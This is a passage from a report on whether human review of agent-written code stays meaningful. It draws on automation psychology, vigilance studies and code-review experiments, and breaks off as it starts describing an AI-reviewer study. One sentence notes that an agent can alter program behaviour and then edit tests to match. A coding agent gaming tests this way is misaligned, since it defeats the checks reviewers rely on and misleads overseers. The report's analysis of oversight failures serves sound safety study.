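# Can Human Review of Agent-Written Code Stay Meaningful Once Reviewers Stop Writing Code?

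## What code review does and what changes when agents write the code

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program before it goes into use. The reviewer asks questions, requests corrections, and approves or rejects the change. Software companies use code review alongside automated tests and other oversight layers, which are successive checks meant to catch faulty changes before they hurt people.

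Code review developed among people who wrote code themselves, which is less and less true of reviewers at the leading AI companies. Coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and change code with little human direction, now produce most of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and some engineers there have written none themselves for months. Few researchers have directly measured whether such engineers can still catch faults by reading code, and review was hard to measure even when people wrote all the code.

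Code review was never as rigorous as its reputation. In 1976 Michael Fagan described formal inspections in the *IBM Systems Journal*, with a moderator, a reader, a recorder, checklists and metrics. Hardly anyone did it that way, as the programmer Kent Beck recalls in *Party of One for Code Review!*. A looser habit of asking someone to take a look spread instead. Open-source projects had a stronger reason to review changes, since their maintainers often did not know who had sent them and could not assume they were safe. But busy reviewers skimmed. Beck admits that he approved changes without having time to understand them, and that others did the same with his. Review today should therefore be compared with this looser practice rather than with Fagan's inspections.

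### One pull request, from proposal to merge

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers cancel an order and get their money back. An engineer writes the feature in a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone checks before they join the main code. The pull request includes a description and a "diff", which shows every line the engineer added or removed. Automated tests run, and then a reviewer, ideally someone who knows that part of the system, opens the pull request.

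The reviewer reads the description to learn what the change should do and the diff to see whether it does that. A good reviewer also opens related files, because serious faults often occur where new code interacts with old code. Suppose the shop's payment software resends any request that gets no answer within ten seconds. Each line of the refund code looks fine and the tests pass, but the code doesn't check whether a refund has already been paid, so on a slow day the shop would pay some customers twice. Only someone who knows about the resending, or thinks to ask, will notice the missing check. The reviewer leaves a comment, the engineer adds the check, and the tests run again. The reviewer then approves the change, and the engineer merges it into the main code.

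The purpose of review that everyone names is finding defects like this one. Review also shares knowledge. The engineer has now learned about the resending, the reviewer has learned how refunds work, and if refunds break next month, two people can repair them. Approval also assigns responsibility, since a second person has put their name to the change. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) makes this last point in practical terms by noting that nobody can page a model at 3 a.m.

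When an agent writes the feature, the engineer types a request, and the agent searches the code, writes the refund function and its tests, runs the tests and opens the pull request. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer then checks the change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The engineer may or may not read the change as well.

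Osmani argues that agents have changed code review in two ways. First, review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could usually read code faster than a junior one could write it, but agents now write code faster than the senior engineer can read it. Second, reviewers used to check the reasoning of a human author, who had weighed alternatives and could explain the choice, whereas an agent's reasoning usually disappears once the diff exists. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

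Osmani regards the missing intent as a tooling problem and suggests having the agent record what it was trying to do and what it ruled out. That would help, but less so in the refund case, because the record will not include resending if the agent never considered it. The tests may not help either, since an agent can change how the program behaves and then "fix" the test to match. For this reason, Osmani advises reviewers to read changes to the tests more carefully than the code itself.

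Knowledge sharing suffers more obviously, because when one engineer works with an agent, at most one person knows anything about the resulting code. In a remark published by Anthropic, one employee described days when everything breaks for no reason they can see, and they then realise they have lost track of the work altogether.

### How much code agents write, and who is left to read it

Anthropic publishes the most carefully defined figure for the share of code written by AI. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged to production, up from the low single digits before its coding agent, Claude Code, was released in February 2025. Company leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its method of attributing code to Claude has gaps and some of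 the remaining lines were auto-generated rather than typed by people.

OpenAI's figure is vaguer. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI writes roughly 80% of the company's code. As The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) points out, this could mean 80% of the lines or some AI involvement in 80% of the work, and the second meaning fits better with Brockman's remark that it is hard to know what share AI is not writing. Google said AI wrote 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with developers reviewing the output, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Six months later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had lost interest in the measure, and the company now tracks productivity and quality instead, according to Fraga's *Pichai diz que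 medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026).

Pichai has a point. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that the exact fraction may depend heavily on what one counts, such as commands that someone runs once and throws away. But whether the share is 75% or 90% hardly matters for review, since a model wrote most of what a reviewer sees either way, and the amount of code matters more. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Someone who spent an hour a day on review in 2024 (an invented figure) would need a full working day to read the 2026 output at the same pace. Lines of code are a crude measure, as Anthropic concedes, but the company also reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

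The people who approve all this are in three different situations, and evidence about one group does not automatically carry over to another.

Many reviewers still write code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by Sonar, a seller of code-checking tools, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. By that estimate, they wrote more than half of their code without significant AI help. AI's share has presumably risen since.

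Other reviewers only direct agents. Nolan (2026) reported in January 2026, in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, that leading engineers at both companies had stopped writing code by hand. An Anthropic employee said in the spring that they had not done so for about five months. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, a self-described purist who until recently refused even autocomplete, now speaks of managing a group of agents, according to Hvylya's *Nobody really edits code anymore*. Some have also stopped reading code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore, and a pseudonymous colleague who recalls that people were still reading it a model generation or so ago. These statements come from a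 handful of people and don't establish how common the habit is. All of these people learned to code, but it is uncertain how long the skill lasts.

Some people who never learned to write code now receive it from an agent. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers outside software development make up about 20% of the more than five million weekly users of Codex, its coding agent. They use it mostly for reports, spreadsheets and analysis, but increasingly also to build small tools that once required an engineer. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, also finds the fastest growth outside the original audience of developers. Many of the small tools these users build probably never go through a pull request. When one does, a reviewer who never learned to code has no coding skill to lose and can judge only what the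 program visibly does.

### What makes a review meaningful

In this report, a review is meaningful if someone reads the change and is able to notice a defect in it, and if noticing one can stop the change.

Bodkin and colleagues instead hold that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and they point out that a person can supervise an agent, correct its course and approve its output without understanding what it made. They are right that understanding matters, as the refund example shows, but here it is a means of catching faults. A reviewer who could explain every line might still miss the double payment, while one who only partly understood the code might catch it by asking an awkward question. The three conditions therefore emphasize whether reviewers catch faults, which can at least be counted.

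They also multiply:

P(caught) = P(read) × P(noticed if read) × P(acted on if noticed)

In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 1,000 proposed changes contain a serious defect. Reviewers read 80% of the changes, notice 50% of the defects in what they read, and stop the change 90% of the time when they notice one. So they read 16 of the 20 faulty changes, notice the defect in 8, and stop about 7. Review therefore stops 36% of the faulty changes (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) and lets about 13 through, even though none of the three rates looks alarming by itself.

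With these numbers, reading every change would raise the result from 36% to 45%, acting on every concern would raise it to 40%, and increasing the chance of noticing a problem from 50% to 75% would raise it to 54%. If a company's reviewers already read every change but don't notice the problems, tightening the rules on mandatory approval addresses the wrong term.

The probabilities in this calculation must apply to faulty changes, which may not be typical. Very long changes are plausibly more likely both to contain a defect and to be skimmed. If reviewers read 80% of all changes but only 60% of the faulty ones, the share of faulty changes they catch drops to 27%.

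Most worries about review concern one part of the process. The worry about volume is that agents will produce more code than reviewers can read. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted agents, review times rose, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviews drew more comments. Those reviewers were evidently still trying, though other records show more changes being merged without review.

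Reviewers can read the code and still miss a defect for several reasons. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, applies most to people who only direct agents. Defects are also harder for everyone to see when the intent behind the code is missing. Psychologists add automation bias (following a machine's output despite other available evidence that it is wrong), automation complacency (checking a machine too little because it has usually been right) and the vigilance decrement (the fall in detection as a monitoring session goes on). Complacency can also reduce how much code gets read, since a person who expects to find nothing may not open the file.

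Whether a reviewer pursues a doubt depends on their time and standing. A reviewer under a deadline may let it go. A reviewer who senses that something is off but can't say what may also let it go, especially if the agent immediately answers the objection with a fluent explanation. Reviewers who never learned to code are probably in the weakest position because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

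### Why counting approvals does not help

Researchers who measure this kind of work define the detection rate as the share of the defects present that a reviewer reports. Doctors call it sensitivity. A false alarm is a report of a defect where there is none. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a defect, which is 2% in the invented example. Experimenters usually tell people to examine the material, so a detection rate from an experiment mostly estimates P(noticed if read), not the other two probabilities.

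When defects are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most objections wrong. Of the 980 sound changes in the example, reviewers read 784. If they wrongly object to 5% of those, they raise about 39 false alarms alongside their 8 correct reports, so only about one objection in six is right. A team used to this ratio may well start overruling its reviewers, which makes it less likely that anyone acts on a real defect.

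Companies have plenty of data on approvals, but those data don't prove oversight. Nicholson (2025) writes in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* that OpenAI stresses that people remain accountable for every line that ships. An approval records who is accountable, but not how carefully that person read the code, or whether they read it at all. Osmani reports that only 16% of pull requests at Anthropic got a substantive review before the company introduced its AI reviewer, and that many of the others got a glance and an approval.

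The approval rate also doesn't measure whether reviewers notice defects. Ignoring false alarms, a perfect reviewer would approve 980 of the 1,000 changes in the earlier example, and a reviewer who reads nothing would approve all 1,000, a difference of only two percentage points. In practice even that difference tends to disappear, because engineers usually repair a faulty change and the repaired version is then approved. Nor does the rate record doubts that a reviewer had but didn't raise. To measure whether reviewers notice defects, somebody has to know where the defects were, either by inserting them on purpose (planted defects) or by waiting for the program to fail and tracing the failure to the change that caused it.

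There is little evidence of that quality on reviewers who have stopped writing code, so much of the case has to rest on laboratory studies of people who supervise machines, experiments that count what code reviewers find, studies of unused skills, and records of agent-written pull requests. Radiology is the usual comparison. For decades, radiologists have checked images alongside software that marks suspicious spots. Medicine also records outcomes, so when a cancer turns up later, researchers can check whether the radiologist missed it and what the software had marked. The comparison is closest for noticing problems and looser for skill loss, because radiologists who use such software still read images every day, while the engineers in question no longer write code, which is how they learned what to look for.

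## Theory and laboratory studies of people who supervise machines

During the Second World War, psychologists began studying people who monitor machines, and by the 1980s they could explain why the job so often goes badly. They were thinking of chemical plants and aircraft, but much of their explanation also applies to a reviewer who approves an agent's code. The most famous experiment applies rather poorly.

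### Bainbridge's argument

The classic paper on this subject, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), describes plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. Operators are left with the rest, including the abnormal cases. They have to watch the machine and take over from it, and automation makes both tasks harder.

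Taking over requires skills that operators acquired by running the plant themselves. An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting in a few steps, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and a classroom course is a poor substitute for that. When the operator has to step in, the plant is probably misbehaving, so the job demands more skill than usual.

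Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Engineers who learned to program before coding agents existed are in much the same position as those operators.

An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Some manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who responds to a sudden alarm has had no chance to do that.

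People who monitor a machine pay little attention to it once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. The company also installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check it. Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because if the computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

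For code, that conclusion is too strong. Checking code can be much easier than writing it, and a reviewer doesn't have to write the refund feature faster than the agent to ask what happens when the payment software sends a request twice. The code also doesn't change while someone reads it. The point about lost practice seems to apply more directly, but Bainbridge inferred it from studies of plant operators and of memory. Whether programmers lose their skills, as some pilots are said to, needs to be measured. If they do, the most reliable agents may leave reviewers the least prepared, which fits Bainbridge's final irony that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training people.

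### Why people miss what they seldom see

Bainbridge based the claim about watching on experiments that began with a military problem. British airborne radar observers, although trained and motivated, missed more German submarines the longer they were on watch. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

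Mackworth's answer, published in 1948, came from a clock test that Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank white face, one step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, about once every hundred steps, it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

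The vigilance decrement was about 10% after the first half hour, and detection then declined more slowly. Performance recovered fully after a break. It also improved sharply after a telephone message urged participants to try harder, which Shalev attributes to the message's encouragement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, instead credits the interruption and reports that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

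Bainbridge cites this research for the claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention to a quiet display for more than about half an hour. But in three early laboratory curves reproduced in *The vigilance decrement*, people still detected most of the signals after their performance declined. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one curve and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

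A person watching for signals can get worse at it in two ways. They may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may tell the two apart as well as ever but want more evidence before reporting a signal. Signal detection theory separates these two changes, and an example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty, and we represent how suspicious each one seems to the reviewer as a score. Sound changes score 40 on average and faulty ones 56. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so some faulty changes seem less suspicious than some sound ones. The gap between the averages, 1.6 standard deviations, measures how well the reviewer can tell the groups apart. Psychologists call this gap sensitivity, or d′ (in medicine, "sensitivity" means the detection rate). The reviewer objects to every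 change that scores above a threshold called the criterion.

| Reviewer objects above | Defects caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 16 | 208 | 212 |
| 56 | 10 | 54 | 64 |
| 64 | 4 | 8 | 24 |

The reviewer has the same ability in every row. Only the threshold moves, and the detection rate drops from about 80% to 20%.

A reviewer who expects few defects and wants to be right as often as possible will raise the threshold, because a given score is less likely to indicate a fault when faults are rare. A change that scores exactly 64 has a 93% chance of being faulty if half of all changes are faulty, but only a 21% chance if 2% are. At the 2% rate, a threshold of about 72 produces the fewest total mistakes, and a reviewer who adopts it catches one defect in 20.

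Researchers have argued for 60 years about whether lower sensitivity (d′) or a stricter threshold explains the vigilance decrement. By the 1970s, most of the evidence pointed to a stricter threshold. Judi See and colleagues (1995) then pooled 42 studies, covering 138 experimental conditions, and found that d′ usually fell too. The average effect size was 0.73, calculated as the drop from the first period of the watch to the last, divided by the experiment's error variation. *The vigilance decrement* questions how much of that drop was real. People in these experiments raise very few false alarms, which makes d′ hard to estimate. They also report no signals and raise no false alarms while looking away or daydreaming, which can appear in the calculation as lower sensitivity combined with a stricter threshold. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) favor the threshold explanation in *Criterion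 shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

Rarity makes people more likely to miss a target, even when they haven't been watching for long. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images resembling X-rayed luggage for a target object. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when 1% did, the fourfold increase that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites. The size of this low-prevalence effect depends on the task. WBUR (2011) reported another example from Wolfe's experiments, in which people missed about four of 20 weapons when the 20 bags holding them were among 40, and eight or nine when the same bags were among 1,000.

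Particular kinds of target can be much rarer than targets in general. For example, a team that sees some defect every week may still go years without seeing one that pays customers twice. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

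A stricter threshold explains much of the low-prevalence effect, but *How one block of trials influences the next* notes that people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Stopping early can't fully explain the effect, because it also occurs when people monitor a moving display and have no point at which to stop. In that setting, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) attribute the effect to a different threshold in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*.

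Trying harder doesn't seem to stop people from missing rare targets. Wolfe writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this behavior. Wolfe's group tested seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one increased detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy mixed in bursts of trials in which targets were common and told people whether they were right. It also raised false alarms, as one would expect if it had mainly lowered the threshold for reporting a target.

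The effect has exceptions. Some misses are slips by people who habitually press the "nothing here" button, and they could correct these if given the chance. Sometimes people do the opposite and count more things as targets as real ones become rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) both contrast the two tendencies and examine the role of feedback. A code reviewer with the second tendency might start objecting to trivial issues.

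### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Mackworth's participants watched the clock without help, but code reviewers usually have help, since the agent has already tested its own work and an AI reviewer may have found nothing wrong. People with such help tend to check less. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) trace both automation complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

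Complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention and one seems to need no supervision, so the person attends to the others. With automation bias, the person either never looks at evidence that contradicts the machine or looks at it but gives it too little weight. The resulting mistakes can be errors of omission, such as missing a fault because no warning appeared, or errors of commission, such as doing what the machine wrongly recommends. In the refund example, a reviewer would commit an error of omission by passing over the missing check because the AI reviewer had not flagged it. It would be an error of commission to believe the agent's statement that the payment software never resends requests when the code that resends them is open on the screen.

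In their model, the inclination to rely on a machine depends on the person, the machine's record and the workload. It grows with each unchecked result that turns out fine, because the next check then seems less necessary, and it falls when somebody notices a failure. Experts as well as beginners are susceptible to complacency and automation bias. Practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Radiologists who receive wrong computer advice are the best-known professional case.

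In the main experiment on complacency, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, that share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

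After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were doing much worse. They detected about 33% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, compared with 82% for the people whose automation kept changing. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation was constant. So the poor detection came from the combination of constant automation and other work to do.

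In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka asked whether people are less vigilant with an automated aid than without one. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, people without an aid monitored better than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Some people with the aid followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be correct.

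### When it is reasonable to check less

Checking a machine less is not always a mistake. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because a person who checks each instrument exactly as often as its record warrants will still miss some failures. A researcher therefore has to specify how much checking would have been right before calling anyone complacent.

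One can make a rough estimate for code. Suppose that a careful reading costs $50 of an engineer's time and catches half of the defects present (more invented numbers). Reading pays off if

P(defect) × ½ × damage > $50

For review to be worthwhile, the potential damage from a defect must exceed $5,000 when 2% of changes contain one, or $50,000 if better agents bring the rate down to 0.2%. A script that renames holiday photos doesn't justify half an hour of review.

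The same formula shows where this defense fails. An undetected fault in refund code could easily cost more than $50,000, so a low average error rate doesn't justify skipping review of that change. High stakes should also lower the reviewer's threshold for objecting. In the suspicion-score example, if a missed defect costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold falls from about 72 to 48, and the reviewer catches 16 defects instead of one. Reviewers may weigh the costs differently, because they have to argue about the 208 false alarms while the shop pays for the missed defects.

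Checking less is also dangerous when reliability can change without anyone noticing. An agent may get worse when its developer replaces the underlying model, or when a team gives it an unfamiliar kind of work. Suppose a reviewer who has come to trust an agent reads one change in 20 and notices half of the defects in what they read. If the defect rate then rises tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%, the next 1,000 changes will contain about 20 defects, and the reviewer will read only one of them on average. It may take 2,000 changes for the reviewer to notice a single defect, which they could easily mistake for bad luck.

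Rational economizing also does not fully explain the 1993 experiment. People whose automation performed at a constant level did badly as a group, even though some of them had automation that stayed at the low level, which a sensible person would watch closely.

### Losing track of the work

A supervisor who is paying attention may still not understand what is going on. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a car-navigation task. Participants chose what to do with help from an expert system, which ranged from no help to full automation. The system then failed, and they had to decide by themselves.

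People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide. Their answers to questions about the situation showed that they knew the facts in front of them about as well as people who had worked by hand but understood less of what those facts meant, which explained the delay. This out-of-the-loop effect was smaller among participants who had kept more control during the task. The experiment was too short for anyone to forget how to navigate, and Endsley and Kiris attributed the effect mainly to the shift from actively working something out to passively following it.

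Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared higher and lower degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation selected actions as well as analyzing information. This suggests that the risk is greater with a coding agent, which decides how to build a feature and then builds it, than with a tool that only underlines suspicious code.

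In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis observes that programmers who work on unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it, because otherwise they soon get stuck. Someone reviewing an agent's change that already passes its tests never gets stuck, so they get no sign that they have misunderstood. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In a study that Spinellis cites, students overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as can openers and sewing machines. This is plausible for code, but Spinellis is applying general psychology rather than reporting an experiment on reviewers. He closes by advising reviewers to be even more vigilant, but the research on rare targets and automation bias suggests that such advice will do little.

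### Applying the experiments to code review

The vigilance decrement is probably the least relevant of these effects, though it is the most famous. The signal in Mackworth's clock test was a brief skip of a pointer, whereas a defect stays in the diff until somebody changes it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline for signals that remain visible, according to *The vigilance decrement*. The decrement is also worse when events come quickly, but reviewers decide how fast to read. They can take breaks too, and a break restored performance on the clock test.

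Code is also much more complicated than a clock face, and experiments on how complex displays affect vigilance have had mixed results. The National Academies describe one in which people watching three displays got worse at detecting signals from the first signal onward, and others in which people watched 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline. Even in those, people missed many signals from the start, so a fresh reviewer may not review code well either.

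Self-pacing helps only if reviewers can use it in practice. Where review has become a bottleneck, as at Anthropic, reviewers may have to keep pace with the queue. Hours of hurried reading would be closer to watching a radar screen, although the text would stay visible.

The low-prevalence effect carries over better to code review. Like reviewers, people in ordinary search experiments decide when to stop looking, and they stop sooner when targets are rare. The effect also isn't limited to searches through cluttered pictures. *You shall not pass* reports it among people comparing pairs of faces to detect fake IDs, which is a bit more like comparing a description with a diff. Reviewers have the advantage of being able to reopen a change and correct a hasty answer. But they often have no particular defect in mind, whereas a baggage screener knows what a gun looks like.

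Automated tests make this effect stronger, even though they make the software safer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and tests stop 80 of them. The reviewer now sees 920 changes, of which 20 are faulty, so prevalence has dropped from 10% to about 2%. Those 20 are also the defects the tests could not find, which is Bainbridge's point about automation leaving people the hard cases. If the reviewer's detection rate falls from 50% to 30% as a result, 14 defects get through, compared with 50 without the tests. The company should keep the tests, but it can't assume that its reviewers still catch half of the defects that reach them.

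Complacency depends more on how engineers organize their day. An engineer who approves one agent's changes while answering another's questions is in roughly the position of the simulator participants who had to steer, manage fuel and watch the automation. Setting aside an hour only for review puts the engineer closer to the participants who only monitored, who did well. Applying the 33% and 82% figures to code would be a mistake, though, because they come from 40 people in a flight simulation, where malfunctions were far more frequent than serious defects are in most software.

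The participants in these experiments could do the task they were supervising, and most of the effects appeared within an hour or two, so reviewers who still write code every day have no special protection. Those who have stopped face the same effects along with any loss of skill. They are also the most exposed to the out-of-the-loop effect, because they no longer work out solutions themselves. Unlike a pilot in an emergency, they can usually take time to study the code before approving it, though this uses up some of the time the agent saved.

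The experiments are a poor guide to how people who never learned to code would review it. Automation bias hardly describes someone who can't read the code, because they have little other evidence to ignore. The low-prevalence effect may not apply to them in its usual form either. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, as expected, but novices became more willing to report one. The statistical evidence for that difference was modest (p = 0.04). The novices were also worse than the experts at telling broken hips from sound ones, regardless of how common fractures were.

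## Experiments that count the defects code reviewers find

Programmers who write code regularly still miss many defects in review. Researchers have measured this by planting defects in code and counting how many the reviewers report. Detection rates for individual defects range from 3% to 76%. Nearly everyone in these experiments programs regularly, so the results give a baseline for judging reviewers who have stopped.

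### Security flaws that reviewers overlook

A program with a security flaw can work normally until someone attacks it, so reviewers get few hints that anything is wrong. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the code inserted user input directly into a database query, which would let an attacker enter database commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks, and 52 of the 80 (65%) reported it. The other 66 received code that failed to reject negative numbers, which worked to the user's advantage. Only 14 of them (21%) noticed, although the fix for both flaws is in principle the same, to check the input before using it.

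The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 20 people found it, but 60 still didn't. The code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 people had reported the first time. Nobody reported the bug on the second look, so searching for a vulnerability apparently didn't help anyone find it.

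A second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), varied the instructions given to reviewers. The 150 participants reviewed a change that exposed sensitive data in a log and protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Of the 33 people given no instructions about security, one noticed the exposed data and seven noticed MD5. Among the 117 asked to look for security problems, about 46% noticed the exposed data and 62% noticed MD5. For the two flaws together, the detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, between four and five times as high. *Less is More* describes detection as eight times more likely, but that figure refers to odds. Adding a security checklist made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the change's flaws.

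This is compatible with the evidence that telling people to be vigilant does little, because "look for security problems" tells reviewers what to look for, whereas "be careful" only asks for more effort. Several of the uninstructed reviewers said they had been concentrating on other things, such as readability. Three said that finding such flaws wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed that somebody else would assess security separately. A company with several layers of oversight could easily encourage that assumption.

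But instructions can't supply missing knowledge. Lack of knowledge or experience was the most common reason people gave for missing MD5, and one participant who had the checklist judged MD5 a good choice. A company also can't name every kind of defect in advance. The double refund isn't a security flaw in the usual sense, so a reviewer looking for security flaws might miss it.

Neither experiment reports how many false alarms the instructions produced. An earlier experiment, which Braz and colleagues cite, counted false alarms when 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, as one would expect if some reviewers object more readily than others.

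### Large changes and fast reading

The size of a change also affects how many of its defects reviewers find. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review one small change and two large ones from a real text editor. In the small change, participants saw 31 lines of new code with three defects. In the large ones, they saw 233 lines with ten defects and 490 lines with nine. On average, they found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

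To check whether the defects in the large changes were simply harder to catch, the researchers compared one kind of mistake that occurred in both sizes. In this mistake, one piece of code passes two values to another in the wrong order. In the refund feature, this might mean swapping the account that pays with the account that receives. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) caught the swap. Of the 25 people who reviewed the 490-line change before the other large one, nine (36%) caught a particular swap there. Ten of those 25 caught the swap in the small change but missed the one in the large change, and none did the opposite.

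A reviewer can find a swap like this, or the missing refund check, only by combining information from two places in the code. People with a larger working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while doing something else, tended to find more of these scattered defects, though the correlation was weak (0.24 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). They did no better on defects visible in one place. The researchers also tried showing related parts of a change next to each other, but this didn't significantly increase the number of defects people found per hour.

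Based on the times Baum and colleagues recorded, participants read the small change at about 220 lines an hour, the 233-line change at 520 and the 490-line change at 1,230. They read the two large changes much faster and missed more defects in them. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because they found 35% of the defects in both large changes despite reading one more than twice as fast as the other. The longer change contained a lot of code that had only been moved, which probably takes less time to read. A limit on lines per hour would therefore be a crude way to enforce careful review.

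Total reviewing time predicted the number of defects found better than anything else the researchers measured. Each extra 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect found. This doesn't prove that making people spend longer would help, since finding and describing defects takes time.

People who set their own pace also don't necessarily choose a good one. Although nobody was rushing them, participants spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large change and 21 on their second, and the number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Code reviewers can slow down, which protects them from some of the problems of watching a radar screen, but when tired they may instead choose to finish early.

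Attention may also decline during a single review. In an experiment with 106 people, Fregnan and colleagues (*First Come First Served*, 2022) found that reviewers were more likely to catch a bug in a file near the top of the list than in one further down. They suggest that attention fades or that the earlier files use up working memory. Most review tools list files alphabetically, according to *Breaking the Alphabet Rethinking File Ordering in Code Review* (2026), so the chance of catching a defect may depend partly on the file's name. Rushing the first reading of the code doesn't seem to save time. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two eye-tracking experiments in which people who did so took longer to find the defect.

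These findings matter for agents because agents can produce large changes so easily. A company could ask for smaller ones, but somebody would still have to read them all. If reviewers read 490 lines at the pace they read the small change, they would need well over two hours instead of 24 minutes. Reviewers did better on the small change, but the experiment didn't test whether splitting a large change into pieces would bring the same improvement. Some scattered defects might be divided between pieces.

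### Starting from a machine's review

Many reviewers now see an AI reviewer's comments before they begin. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects the human review. They recruited 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, and analyzed 72 of their reviews. The code came from six small programs, including a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, each with a Java and a Python version. The versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines, and the researchers planted one to seven issues in each.

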